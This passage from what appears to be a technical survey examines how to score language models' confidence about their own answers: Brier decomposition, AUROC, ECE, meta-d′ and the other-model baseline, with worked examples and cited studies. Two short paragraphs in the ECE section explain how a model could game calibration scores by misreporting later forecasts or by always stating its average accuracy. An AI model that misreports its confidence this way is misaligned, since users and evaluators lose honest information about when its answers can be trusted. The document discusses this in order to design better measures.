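B and C are about equally miscalibrated by this measure, but B's forecasts separate the successes from the failures. When the base rate is the reference forecast, the skill score equals (resolution − reliability)/uncertainty, so it is positive only when resolution is larger than the reliability term.

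Siegert gives a simpler way to calculate the parts, which also shows what they mean in practice. It replaces each forecast with the success rate of its group. B's 90% becomes 100%, its 50% becomes 0%, and its Brier score falls from 0.106 to zero. This drop is the reliability term, or how much a user could gain by learning the actual success rate behind each of B's forecasts. Resolution is the difference between the base rate's score (0.24) and the corrected forecasts' score (zero). Correcting C's forecasts changes 95% to 60%, which only makes C as good as A.

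This correction works well when each forecast occurs many times. If a model gave a different number for every task, each group would contain one task, with a success rate of 0% or 100%, and the corrected forecasts would look perfect even if the originals were random. Siegert mentions smoother corrections, such as logistic regression, that avoid this problem. Testing the correction on tasks that were not used to choose it is a further safeguard.

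Testers often group nearby forecasts into ranges called bins instead, but then the parts may not add up to the Brier score. If all of B's forecasts went into one bin, with an average forecast of 74% and a success rate of 60%, the formula would give 0.0196 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.2596 instead of B's actual Brier score of 0.106. The bin would hide the most useful part of B's forecasts, the difference between 90% and 50%.

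### AUROC

AUROC is the usual name for the ranking accuracy quoted in earlier sections: the chance that a random success received a higher forecast than a random failure, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the forecast for a success and s⁻ the forecast for a failure. The example has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. B ranks all 24 correctly and scores 1. A and C tie on all 24 and score 0.5. Without the half credit for ties, A and C would score 0, as if they had ranked every failure above every success. How ties are scored matters for real models too. In Dai and Wang's experiment, each model's three most common confidence values made up 78% to 92% of its responses.

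AUROC uses only the order of the forecasts, so it does not measure overconfidence. If B had forecast 99% for the successes and 98% for the failures, its AUROC would still be 1, but its Brier score would be 0.384, worse than C's. A user who trusted those forecasts would have expected the model to solve nearly everything.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, conclude from this that AUROC is less useful than calibration once people rely on a model. That is true when users see the model's confidence numbers but have no record of its past results. With such a record, they can often correct the miscalibration, as Kadavath and colleagues did with a single adjustment.

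### Expected calibration error and its bins

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of calibration. The tester divides the forecasts into bins, finds the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of tasks:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |ȳₖ − s̄ₖ|

Here s̄ₖ is the average forecast in bin k. If B's two forecasts fall into separate bins, its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26. If they share a bin, its ECE is |0.6 − 0.74| = 0.14, because B's underconfidence about the successes partly cancels its overconfidence about the failures. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns about such cancellation. With two bins of equal width, B's score depends on whether a forecast of exactly 50% belongs to the upper or the lower bin.

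Round-number forecasts make the problem worse, since they often fall on the boundaries between bins. Dai and Wang calculated ECE in several ways for the same answers and confidence ratings on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects:

| Binning method | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bins of equal width | 0.082 | 0.115 |
| 20 bins of equal width | 0.102 | 0.145 |
| 10 bins with equal numbers of answers | 0.051 | 0.078 |

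GPT-5.2 is better calibrated than Llama in every row. But if one paper reported GPT-5.2's 0.082 and another reported Llama's 0.078, a reader comparing the two would conclude that Llama is better calibrated. The rating scale also affects ECE. When Dai and Wang asked for confidence from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, Llama's ECE with ten equal-width bins fell from 0.115 to 0.082.

Small samples push ECE upwards because chance deviations in either direction count as error. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) derives this bias and shows that it shrinks as the sample grows. If every task had a 60% chance of success, a forecaster who said so would still have an average ECE of about 0.12 on ten tasks and 0.012 on 1,000. Splitting the 1,000 tasks among ten bins would raise the error to about 0.04. Using fewer, wider bins reduces this bias but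 can hide real miscalibration.

The number of bins can be chosen from the data. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which takes the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. This reduces the bias from binning.

### How a constant forecast can look perfectly calibrated

Forecaster A has an ECE of zero without knowing anything about individual tasks, and *JUCAL* (2026) notes that a classifier can get a perfect ECE in the same way. GPT-5.2 had an average ECE of 0.08 and an average AUROC of 0.88 across Dai and Wang's three question sets. It could have reduced its ECE to zero by stating its average accuracy on each set as its confidence for every question in that set, but its AUROC within each set would then have been 0.5.

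*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that when a model is very accurate, uniformly high confidence produces a deceptively low ECE. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 99% confidence has an ECE of only 0.04, even though its confidence does not match its average accuracy.

ECE is also not a proper score, because honest forecasts can do worse than uninformative ones. Suppose a forecaster knows the exact chance of success for each task, and the chances are all different and between one-third and two-thirds. If the tester groups only identical forecasts, each group has one task and a success rate of 0% or 100%, so every forecast is at least one-third away from its group's success rate. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example in which a truthful forecaster's ECE is at least one-third,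 while always forecasting 50% gives an ECE close to zero. The paper finds that forecasting the base rate also scores better than forecasting honestly on the other calibration measures known before it, including some that do not use bins.

A forecaster who sees the results along the way can also cheat by misreporting later forecasts to make up for earlier bad luck, as *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes. Suppose a model correctly gives ten tasks a 50% chance each, and six succeed. It then meets two tasks that it is certain to fail. If it honestly forecasts 0% for both, its ECE is 0.083. If it says 50% for both, six of its twelve 50% forecasts have come true and its ECE is zero. The false forecasts correctly worsen its Brier score, from 0.208 to 0.25.

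Researchers are trying to build calibration measures without these incentives. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) makes small changes to binned ECE to produce truthful measures for forecasters that make all their predictions together. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* proves that, when forecasts are made one after another, no measure can be exactly truthful and also meet the paper's other requirements, though approximate truthfulness is possible. Making a calibration measure truthful does not make it a test of discrimination, so a benchmark would still need to check whether the forecasts distinguish one task from another.

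### Choosing a measure for each use

When forecasts decide whether a model should attempt a task, the most direct measure is the payoff from following them. With the earlier threshold of 75%, where a success earns one point and a failure loses three, a user who follows A attempts nothing and earns zero. Following B earns six points, and following C loses six. If a failure loses only half a point, the threshold falls to one-third, and a user following any of the three would attempt all ten tasks and earn four points. Attempting only the six tasks B ranked highest would have earned six, but B's 50% forecasts were too high, so a user who took them literally would attempt the other four as well.

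If the tester doesn't know the penalty, the Brier score is a sensible default because it weights all thresholds equally. AUROC is more useful if each user can set a threshold from past results, because the absolute level of the forecasts then matters less.

Routing means sending each task to whichever of several models is most likely to solve it. This requires forecasts that are comparable between models, which AUROC does not test. If 20 points are added to all of one model's forecasts, its AUROC may stay the same, but the router will send it tasks that better models should get. Calibration alone isn't enough either, because if every model always forecasts its average accuracy, the router sends every task to the model with the highest average and the forecasts add nothing. The Brier score against each model's expected accuracy tests both calibration and how well forecasts separate successes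 from failures. Yang and colleagues discuss routing but do not test it. A direct test would check whether routing solves more tasks than the best single model.

When a user simply sees a probability next to an answer, calibration matters most. The reliability term summarises calibration, and a reliability diagram, which plots success rates against forecasts, shows which forecasts are miscalibrated. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. Resolution is also worth reporting, to rule out a constant forecast.

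Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined public reports on nine model releases or families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They propose that every benchmark report a calibration score alongside its main score, which would require only a confidence estimate for each answer and a record of whether the answer was correct. If that score were expected calibration error (ECE) alone, a developer could achieve a perfect score by training a model to report its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

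A metacognition benchmark should report the Brier score with its reliability and resolution, the skill score with its reference forecast, and AUROC. It should also report accuracy, because accuracy affects several of these numbers. Dai and Wang recommend adding meta-d′, a measure from psychology that aims to separate self-monitoring from ability at the task. Publishing every forecast with its result would let readers recalculate the scores using their own bins and penalties.

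## Separating self-knowledge from ability

A model's accuracy affects most of the scores in the previous section. If a model forecasts its overall success rate for every task, its Brier score is 0.25 when it solves 50% of its tasks and 0.0475 when it solves 95%. The second score is far better, but neither set of forecasts distinguishes the tasks the model will solve from those it will fail. The Brier skill score removes the effect of accuracy in this case by giving both sets zero. When forecasts do distinguish between tasks, the skill score and AUROC still depend on the model's ability.

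Suppose two models take a true-or-false exam with 100 questions. The strong model knows 80 answers and guesses the other 20, getting 10 of them right. The weak model knows 20 answers and guesses the other 80, getting 40 of them right. Both know exactly when they are guessing, so they assign 100% confidence to the answers they know and 50% to their guesses.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
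| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Brier score | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Brier skill score | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.67 |

The two models have equally good self-knowledge, but the strong one scores better on every measure. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) explains why its AUROC is higher. Nobody can predict which guesses will be right, so AUROC falls as the share of guesses rises. Lucky guesses make up 10 of the strong model's 90 right answers and 40 of the weak model's 60.

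How much a model's ability affects its AUROC depends on the type of question. When a model has to write its own answer, guesses are nearly always wrong, so a model that identified its guesses could have an AUROC close to 1 at any level of accuracy. Ability may still matter in other ways. For example, a strong model's few remaining mistakes may be subtle and hard for anyone to notice.

High accuracy also makes AUROC imprecise. A model that makes no mistakes has no AUROC, because there are no failures to compare with its successes. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, could tell if invented patients had Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression. The model was right in 93.5% of the 108 cases that had a correct answer, so its AUROC of 0.876 depends on only seven mistakes.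 Each patient appeared with three wordings of the prompt, and the seven mistakes came from at most six patients. In an exploratory comparison of several GPT models, the stronger models did not always have better discrimination, so accuracy does not fully determine AUROC.

### Signal detection theory and meta-d′

Psychologists had the same problem when they compared people with different abilities. Their usual remedy comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical model of choosing between two options under uncertainty.

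Suppose a language model has to decide whether sentences are positive or negative. The theory assumes that each sentence gives the model some amount of internal evidence, x. The values of x for positive and negative sentences form two overlapping bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the curve for positive sentences is centred at a higher value. The distance between the two centres is called d′ ("d-prime"). The model answers "positive" whenever x is above some cutoff.

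A tester cannot observe x but can calculate d′ from the answers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The measure d′ equals z(H) − z(F). H is the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive, F is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If H is 84% and F is 16%, their z values are 1 and −1, so d′ is 2. A model that leans towards answering "positive" might have shares of 93% and 31% instead, but its d′ would still be 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2. The measure therefore separates a model's ability to tell the sentences apart from its preference for one answer.

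The same evidence can also guide confidence. If x is close to the midpoint between the curves, either answer could easily be wrong. If positive and negative sentences are equally common and the cutoff is at the midpoint, the chance that an answer is right is

1 / (1 + e^(−d′|x|))

where x is the distance from the midpoint. With a d′ of 2, this is 55% at a distance of 0.1 and 95% at a distance of 1.5. An ideal observer is an imaginary test-taker whose confidence follows this probability exactly. Its d′ therefore determines how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

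Real test-takers usually do worse than that. In 2012, Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced meta-d′, which is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that a real test-taker gave. The calculation has four steps:

1. Count how often the model gave each confidence rating, separately for right and wrong "positive" answers and right and wrong "negative" answers.
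2. Calculate d′ from the answers alone.
3. Find the d′ at which an ideal observer, leaning equally towards one answer, would have been most likely to produce the ratings in step 1. This is meta-d′.
4. Divide meta-d′ by d′.

The resulting ratio measures metacognitive efficiency, which is how much of the available information the model used to judge its own answers. A ratio of 1 means that the model used all of it, and a ratio of 0 means that the model's confidence was unrelated to whether its answers were right.

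Suppose one model has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4, while another has a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 0.9. If neither leans towards one answer and both use a fine-grained confidence scale, the theory implies the following:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 69% |
| meta-d′ | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Ratio | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| AUROC of an ideal observer with the same d′ | 0.80 | 0.66 |

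The first model has the higher AUROC, but the second comes much closer to the best it could do at its level of ability. Someone choosing between them should still prefer the first, because it is right more often and its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. The ratio is more useful to a developer, because it shows that the first model's confidence could improve a lot even if its answers stayed the same.

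The ratio can also be above 1. A model that detects a mistake after answering has information it did not have when it chose its answer, so its confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than its d′ would predict.

### How well the ratio works in people

If the ratio removed the effect of ability, it would not change when a task became easier. Guggenmos tested this with the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments in which people answered questions and rated their confidence. The main analysis covered 1,757 people who each made at least 400 two-choice decisions and performed clearly better than chance. Since the ratio has d′ in its denominator, an error in measuring d′ could create a false relationship between the two. To avoid this, Guggenmos measured d′ on half of each person's decisions and the ratio on the other half.

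The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ fell slightly as ability rose, with a regression coefficient of −0.08. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ instead of dividing by it worked worse, with a coefficient of −0.17. Simulations suggested that noise in confidence ratings could explain the relationship between the ratio and ability. When Guggenmos added random noise to simulated confidence ratings, the ratio dropped towards zero for simulated people who were close to guessing, rose as they improved, and then slowly declined once they were right more than about 80% of the time. However, the relationship in real people might not be purely a measurement error, since people who are better at a task could also be genuinely better or worse at judging themselves.

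The ratio was also unreliable in short experiments. Guggenmos split each person's decisions into two halves and measured how well the ratios from the two halves correlated across people. The correlation was 0.6 or lower with fewer than 400 decisions per half, about 0.7 with 400 to 600, and about 0.85 with 600 to 800. The correlation also rose with accuracy. In simulations with 400 to 600 decisions, it was about 0.4 for people who were right 60% of the time and about 0.8 for people who were right 80% of the time. Guggenmos therefore recommends at least 400 decisions per person and an accuracy of around 80%.

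*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures using six large datasets from the same database, three of which included tasks of different difficulty. The table shows how much several measures changed between the hardest and easiest tasks, in standard deviations (Cohen's d). An ideal measure would not change with difficulty.

| Measure | Change from hard to easy tasks |
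|---|---|
| AUROC | 2.29 |
| meta-d′ | 2.47 |
| meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 |
| meta-d′ divided by d′ | −0.18 |
| AUROC divided by the ideal observer's AUROC | −0.39 |
| Meta-noise | −0.29 |
| Meta-uncertainty | 0.06 |

Meta-noise and meta-uncertainty come from more detailed models of how people form confidence judgements. Meta-uncertainty changed least, but was much less precise than the other measures. To test precision, Rahnev lowered a few confidence ratings for right answers and raised a few for wrong ones, then checked how clearly each measure fell. Relative to its normal fluctuations, meta-uncertainty fell only a little more than half as much as the other measures did on average.

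Rahnev found better reliability within a session than Guggenmos had, with correlations averaging 0.86 across the 17 measures with just 100 decisions. A likely reason is that Rahnev analysed one difficulty level at a time, while many of the experiments Guggenmos used mixed several conditions. Reliability across days was poor. In the only dataset covering several days, the ratio's reliability was 0.42 even with 400 decisions per day, compared with 0.84 for d′.

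Rahnev found no measure clearly better overall than the ratio, and recommends it as a good default, together with at least one other measure. Rahnev also warns that a ratio below 1 does not prove that a person lost information between making a decision and judging it. Mixing easy and hard tasks, for example, can also raise or lower the ratio.

Some of these problems are smaller for language models. A model can answer thousands of questions in one test, and an unchanged model's ability does not vary from day to day. But mixing easy and hard questions still affects the ratio, and most AI benchmarks do this on purpose.

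### The ratio in language models

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to language models in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (DMC). They turned multiple-choice questions into two-choice ones by pairing the right option with each wrong option, in both orders. They fitted two signal detection models. One estimated the language model's ability from its answers alone, and the other estimated the ability it would need to produce its confidence ratings if its self-knowledge were ideal. The DMC score is the second estimate divided by the first, which Liu and colleagues call closely analogous to the ratio of meta-d′ to d′.

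Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on eight sets of questions, including mathematics, medicine and business ethics. AUROC, expected calibration error and the Brier score varied between these sets, with standard deviations of 26% to 73% of their averages, while DMC scores varied by less than 1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that DMC separates self-knowledge from ability.

Stable scores are weak evidence that a measure separates self-knowledge from ability, because a measure unaffected by self-knowledge could also be stable. A model's self-knowledge might also differ between mathematics and ethics, and a good measure should detect any such difference. The scores are also suspiciously stable. With one way of asking for confidence, they ranged only from 0.319 to 0.328 across the eight sets. Even with 10,000 questions, the ratio usually has a margin of error of several hundredths, and most of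 these sets are much smaller.

The method of measuring confidence made a much bigger difference. GPT-3.5's DMC score was 0.32 when Wang and colleagues asked for its confidence and 0.60 when they measured how often its repeated answers agreed. GPT-4 scored 0.36 and 0.72 with the same two methods, and Llama 2 scored 0.25 and 0.38. The stronger models scored higher with each method, but GPT-4 scored lower with stated confidence than Llama 2 did with agreement. A DMC score therefore depends on both the model and the method, so comparisons between models are only fair if they use the same method.

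In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) argue that researchers should use meta-d′ itself whenever possible. They gave three models 20,000 sentences to classify as positive or negative, 10,000 to classify as spoken or written, and 10,000 to check for a deleted "the". The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Task | Model | d′ | Ratio | AUROC |
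|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral Medium | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Spoken or written | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral Medium | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Deleted "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral Medium | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

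GPT-5's ratio was nearly the same on all three tasks, while its AUROC rose and fell with its d′. Across all nine rows, the rank correlation between AUROC and d′ was 0.9. AUROC and the ratio can rank results in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the first task had a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower ratio (0.69 against 0.77). When Servajean and Servajean compared different models on the same task, AUROC and the ratio mostly agreed, so using the ratio made the most difference in comparisons between tasks.

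Low ability was probably not the only reason for the low AUROCs. On the deleted-word task, Mistral's meta-d′ was 0.86. An ideal observer with that d′ and a fine-grained confidence scale would have an AUROC of about 0.64, but Mistral's was 0.55. Mistral used essentially two of the five confidence levels, so many of its right and wrong answers had the same confidence rating. The ratio is supposed to be unaffected by how a model uses the scale, although Rahnev found that in people it rises somewhat with average confidence.

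### Open questions and the information measure

Calculating d′ requires a choice between two options, but many benchmarks ask open-ended questions. A model answering a trivia question in its own words has no positive and negative sentences to tell apart, so H and F can't be calculated.

A tester can force the calculation of meta-d′/d′ by treating right and wrong answers as the two types. But as Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, the model doesn't choose between "right" and "wrong", so the tester has to calculate d′ from its confidence ratings. Meta-d′ comes from the same ratings, so the ratio compares two versions of the same quantity and has to be near 1. In Cacioli's data, ratios calculated this way almost perfectly tracked a different property, namely whether confidence varied more among wrong answers or right ones (a rank correlation of 0.95).

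Early versions of the paper used this ratio. The July 2026 version replaces it with a measure from information theory:

Metacognitive information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before the model's confidence is known, and I is how much the confidence reduces that uncertainty. Suppose a model gets half its answers right, so H is one bit. If it is right 90% of the time when its confidence is high and 10% of the time when it is low, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the measure, I/H, is 0.53. Constant confidence scores 0, and confidence that completely separates right from wrong answers scores 1. The measure works for any task with right and wrong answers and does not assume normal distributions.

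Cacioli applied it to four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven levels of randomness, for 224,000 answers in total. Confidence meant the average log probability the model gave to the words in its answer, rather than a number it stated. On TriviaQA, the measure ranged from 0.15 for Gemma 2, the most accurate of the four, to 0.30 for base Llama 3, the least accurate.

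When Cacioli kept only the most confident half of the answers, Llama's accuracy rose from 48% to 74%, and Gemma's rose from 63% to 80%. Across all four models, the gain was larger where the information measure was higher.

An earlier version of the paper reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence. Cacioli withdrew this result after finding that the automatic marking often rejected right answers inside longer sentences, missing 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After the correction, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points and its confidence fell from the most informative of the four models to the third most. The rank correlation between accuracy and how informative confidence was came to −0.8 on TriviaQA and zero on a second set of questions. Marking errors are especially harmful in tests of self-knowledge, because a model that is rightly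 confident in an answer looks overconfident if the marker wrongly rejects it.

Cacioli disagrees with Servajean and Servajean less than their recommendations suggest. Both papers consider the ratio suitable for two-choice tasks. Servajean and Servajean write that researchers can extend it to open questions by labelling answers right or wrong, but that some of its assumptions may then fail. Cacioli's objection is stronger and, for open questions, convincing. These questions provide no separate measurement of ability to divide by, so more data or a closer fit to bell curves would not help.

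However, the information measure does not fully replace the ratio, because it does not separate self-knowledge from ability. In the true-or-false exam, both models knew exactly when they were guessing, yet the strong model's metacognitive information is 0.57 and the weak model's is 0.18. Dividing by H adjusts for how uncertain correctness is overall, but not for how much a model could have known about its own answers. The measure does show how informative a model's confidence is, which is what a user needs to know. It ranked Cacioli's four models in the same order as AUROC did on both sets of questions.

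For two-choice tasks, the ratio is the better way to compare models of different ability. For open questions, a tester can report AUROC or metacognitive information but should not treat either as adjusted for ability. A tester could use the ratio by turning open questions into two-choice ones, as DMC does with multiple-choice questions. But recognising the right answer among two is a different task from producing it, and a model may judge its own performance more accurately on one than on the other. The ratio is also problematic for forecasts made before the model answers, because meta-d′ describes confidence in a choice already made.

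The ratio also becomes unstable when d′ is small, because small errors in the denominator cause large errors in the result. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, ran the same Llama model on the same 3,000 questions with its parameters stored at two levels of numerical precision. The ratio for arts and literature questions rose from 0.61, the lowest of four subjects, to 1.54, the highest, while the ranking of the subjects by AUROC did not change. All the d′ values were below 0.9, and Rahnev advises using tasks with a d′ above 1. The study also applied the ratio to open questions, so it is stronger evidence against that practice than against using the ratio on two-choice tasks.

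### Matching tasks to each model

A tester can also control for ability by giving each model tasks that it solves about half the time. Any model that always quotes its base rate then scores 0.25, and each test has plenty of both successes and failures. Barkan and colleagues used this success rate for the contracts they offered to models. For two-choice questions the target should be higher, because guessing alone gets about half of them right, which is one reason Guggenmos recommends 80%. Meta-HCH-Bench controls for ability in the scores it reports rather than in the choice of tasks.

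The test can be unfair even when two models have the same success rate. As in the earlier example of two models with 70% accuracy, a model with the same chance of solving every task gets a worse Brier score than one that always solves some tasks and never solves the others, even if both forecast perfectly. The first model also gets an AUROC of 0.5, while the second gets 1.

The tester therefore has to match the spread of difficulty as well as the average. For example, each model could get equal numbers of tasks on which its expected accuracy is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A model that perfectly forecast its expected accuracy on each task before attempting it would then have a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.82, whatever its ability. Differences between models' scores would come from their forecasts and from chance. The disadvantage is that the tester has to run each model many times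 on a large pool of tasks to find suitable ones.

The way the tester selects tasks can also make an accurate forecast look overconfident. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks. It solves 900 in one run, and the tester keeps all 100 failures and a random 100 of the successes. The model solved half of the selected tasks in that run, so a forecast of 90% looks overconfident by 40 percentage points. But the forecast is accurate, because the model would solve about 90% of the same tasks in a new run. To avoid this error, the tester should select tasks using one set of runs and score the forecasts against another.

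Rerunning the model does not help if it always gives the same answers, because it will fail the same 100 tasks again. Selecting tasks by result then makes even good forecasts look bad. Suppose the model solves 80% of the tasks it gives itself an 80% chance of solving. If the tester keeps every failure but only one in nine successes, the model will have solved 31% of the remaining tasks in that group. AUROC will stay about the same, because randomly removing successes does not change how a typical success compares with a typical failure. Balancing the results this way therefore worsens calibration scores without removing the effect of ability on AUROC.

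Matching also gives different models different tasks. To find tasks that a strong model fails, the tester may have to include more obscure science questions and fewer pop culture questions. Cacioli found that confidence was least informative on science and technology questions for all four models and most informative on pop culture for three of them. For Gemma, the measure was 0.08 in science and 0.28 in pop culture. A strong model could therefore score worse than a weak one just because its test contained more science. Keeping the same mix of subjects in every model's test would reduce this problem, if each subject has enough tasks of the right difficulty.

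Another way to control for ability is to compare equally accurate versions of the same model. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) does this to study the effects of training. Accuracy stayed largely stable across its training methods, so changes in AUROC were more likely to reflect changes in self-knowledge. This approach works well for testing a training method, but it cannot show whether a much stronger model has better self-knowledge than a weaker one.

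Experiments with people often make the next question harder after right answers and easier after wrong ones. This keeps accuracy steady but mixes easy and hard questions. Guggenmos warns that the mixture can inflate measures of metacognition, including the ratio, because people can give lower confidence to the harder questions. If difficulty varies more for one person than for another, the inflation will differ between them.

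Rahnev recommends using a single difficulty level where possible. This can work for language models when confidence is given after answering, since the evidence for an answer still varies from question to question. But if forecasts are made before answering and scored against expected accuracy, the test needs tasks of varying difficulty. If a model has the same chance of success on every task, the correct forecast is the same for all of them, and the test cannot measure discrimination. The drawback of varying the difficulty is that a model can score well just by recognising which questions look hard.

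## Whether a model predicts itself or only the difficulty of the question

A model can forecast its own results well from question difficulty alone, because some questions look hard to everyone. Suppose models A and B take the same 100-question test. Both answer 40 easy questions correctly and fail 40 hard ones. Of the remaining 20, A answers ten correctly and B answers the other ten correctly. A forecaster who recognises the easy and hard questions, but can't tell which model will solve which of the remaining 20, might forecast a 100% chance of success on the easy ones, 0% on the hard ones and 50% on the rest. These forecasts have an AUROC of 0.98 for each model's results.

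Even if A made these forecasts about itself, its high score would not show self-knowledge, because B could have made the same forecasts about A. On the 20 questions where the two models' results differ, the forecasts have an AUROC of 0.5. Perfect self-knowledge would raise A's score on the full test by only 0.02.

A shared difficulty signal is a sense, common to many models, of how hard a question is. A user could use it to avoid giving model A the 40 hard questions, but not to decide whether to give one of the other 20 to model A or model B.

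### The other-model baseline

One way to test for self-knowledge is to score other models' forecasts against A's results. If A knows something specific about itself, its own forecasts should do better than B's. The comparison has to run in both directions, because B may simply be a better forecaster. If S(A→B) is the AUROC of A's forecasts for B's results, then

Own-model advantage = ½ [S(A→A) − S(B→A) + S(B→B) − S(A→B)]

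Suppose A's forecasts score 0.70 on its own results and 0.71 on B's, while B's forecasts score 0.80 on its own results and 0.75 on A's. B forecasts better than A by 0.05 on A's results and by 0.09 on B's. The own-model advantage is ½ (−0.05 + 0.09) = 0.02, so each model does slightly better on itself than its general forecasting skill would suggest.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special knowledge of their own correctness. However, Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been just as accurate. The similar accuracy of the two models is therefore weak evidence about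 self-knowledge.

When the forecasters could also see the answer, Qwen, the stronger model on these questions, predicted both models' results better than Llama did.

### One scale of difficulty, many thresholds

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) reports the broadest test of forecasts that models make before attempting a task. It defines "individuated metacognition" as a model's ability to judge, without attempting a question, whether it in particular can answer it, using more than the signal it shares with other models.

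They tested 20 models, from older ones such as Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks of 421 to 1,000 questions each:

- **SQuAD:** factual questions, without the Wikipedia passages that normally come with them.
- **MMLU-Pro:** questions from many academic subjects, without the answer options.
- **LegalBench:** questions about clauses in contracts.
- **MathBench:** their name for a set of competition mathematics problems.
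- **Omni-MATH:** olympiad mathematics problems.
- **SciCode:** scientific programming tasks.

Each model received a question, gave brief reasons, and predicted, yes or no, whether it could answer correctly without further help. Moran and Whiting then looked for patterns in these predictions across models.

Ordinary correlations can hide such patterns. Suppose two models rank ten questions identically by difficulty, but one answers yes to the easiest eight and the other only to the easiest four. The correlation between their answers is 0.41. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each yes or no depends on whether a hidden continuous score passes a threshold, and estimates the correlation between the hidden scores. In this example, that correlation is 1.

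Moran and Whiting then used factor analysis to find how many scales they needed to explain these correlations. One scale accounted for 55% of the variance on SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro. The models seemed to rank questions in much the same order and differ mainly in how hard a question had to look before they said no. The pattern was less clear elsewhere. LegalBench had two scales of similar importance, and the mathematics and programming data violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

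Pareto AI's *LLM Metacognition*, an earlier account of the project, describes a further check on SQuAD. The researchers added a fixed pattern to the internal activity of Mistral-7B that made it more or less inclined to say yes. By adjusting only the pattern's strength, they could match the answers of each of 19 other models about 80% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance (two models that each say yes to a random 80% of questions agree on 68%), but the strength needed to match each model also closely followed that model's threshold.

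Models' forecasts can share a scale even if each model predicts itself accurately, because models that succeed on the same questions will then make similar forecasts. On SQuAD, one scale explained about 68% of the variance in the models' actual results. Moran and Whiting therefore checked whether the scale behind the forecasts matched the scale behind the results. The correlation between the two was 0.59 across all SQuAD questions, but fell to 0.23 when they kept only questions that 10% to 90% of models answered correctly and 10% to 90% expected to answer correctly. The same filter lowered the correlation from 0.43 to 0.08 on Omni-MATH and from 0.21 to zero on MathBench.

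Part of this fall is a statistical effect of removing the easiest and hardest questions. This narrows the range of difficulty, which usually weakens a correlation, just as height predicts weight less well among people of similar height. But the result still shows that much of the apparent accuracy came from questions on which nearly all the models agreed.

### Comparing models in pairs

The pairwise test measures self-knowledge more directly. It checks whether, when one model predicts it will answer a question correctly and another predicts it won't, the first succeeds where the second fails more often than the reverse. For each pair of models, Moran and Whiting calculated the differences between the two forecasts and between the two results on every question. They then correlated these differences using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for perfect agreement in order and 0 for no relationship.

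The average correlation was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MathBench. Although not due to chance, they were too small to be of much use.

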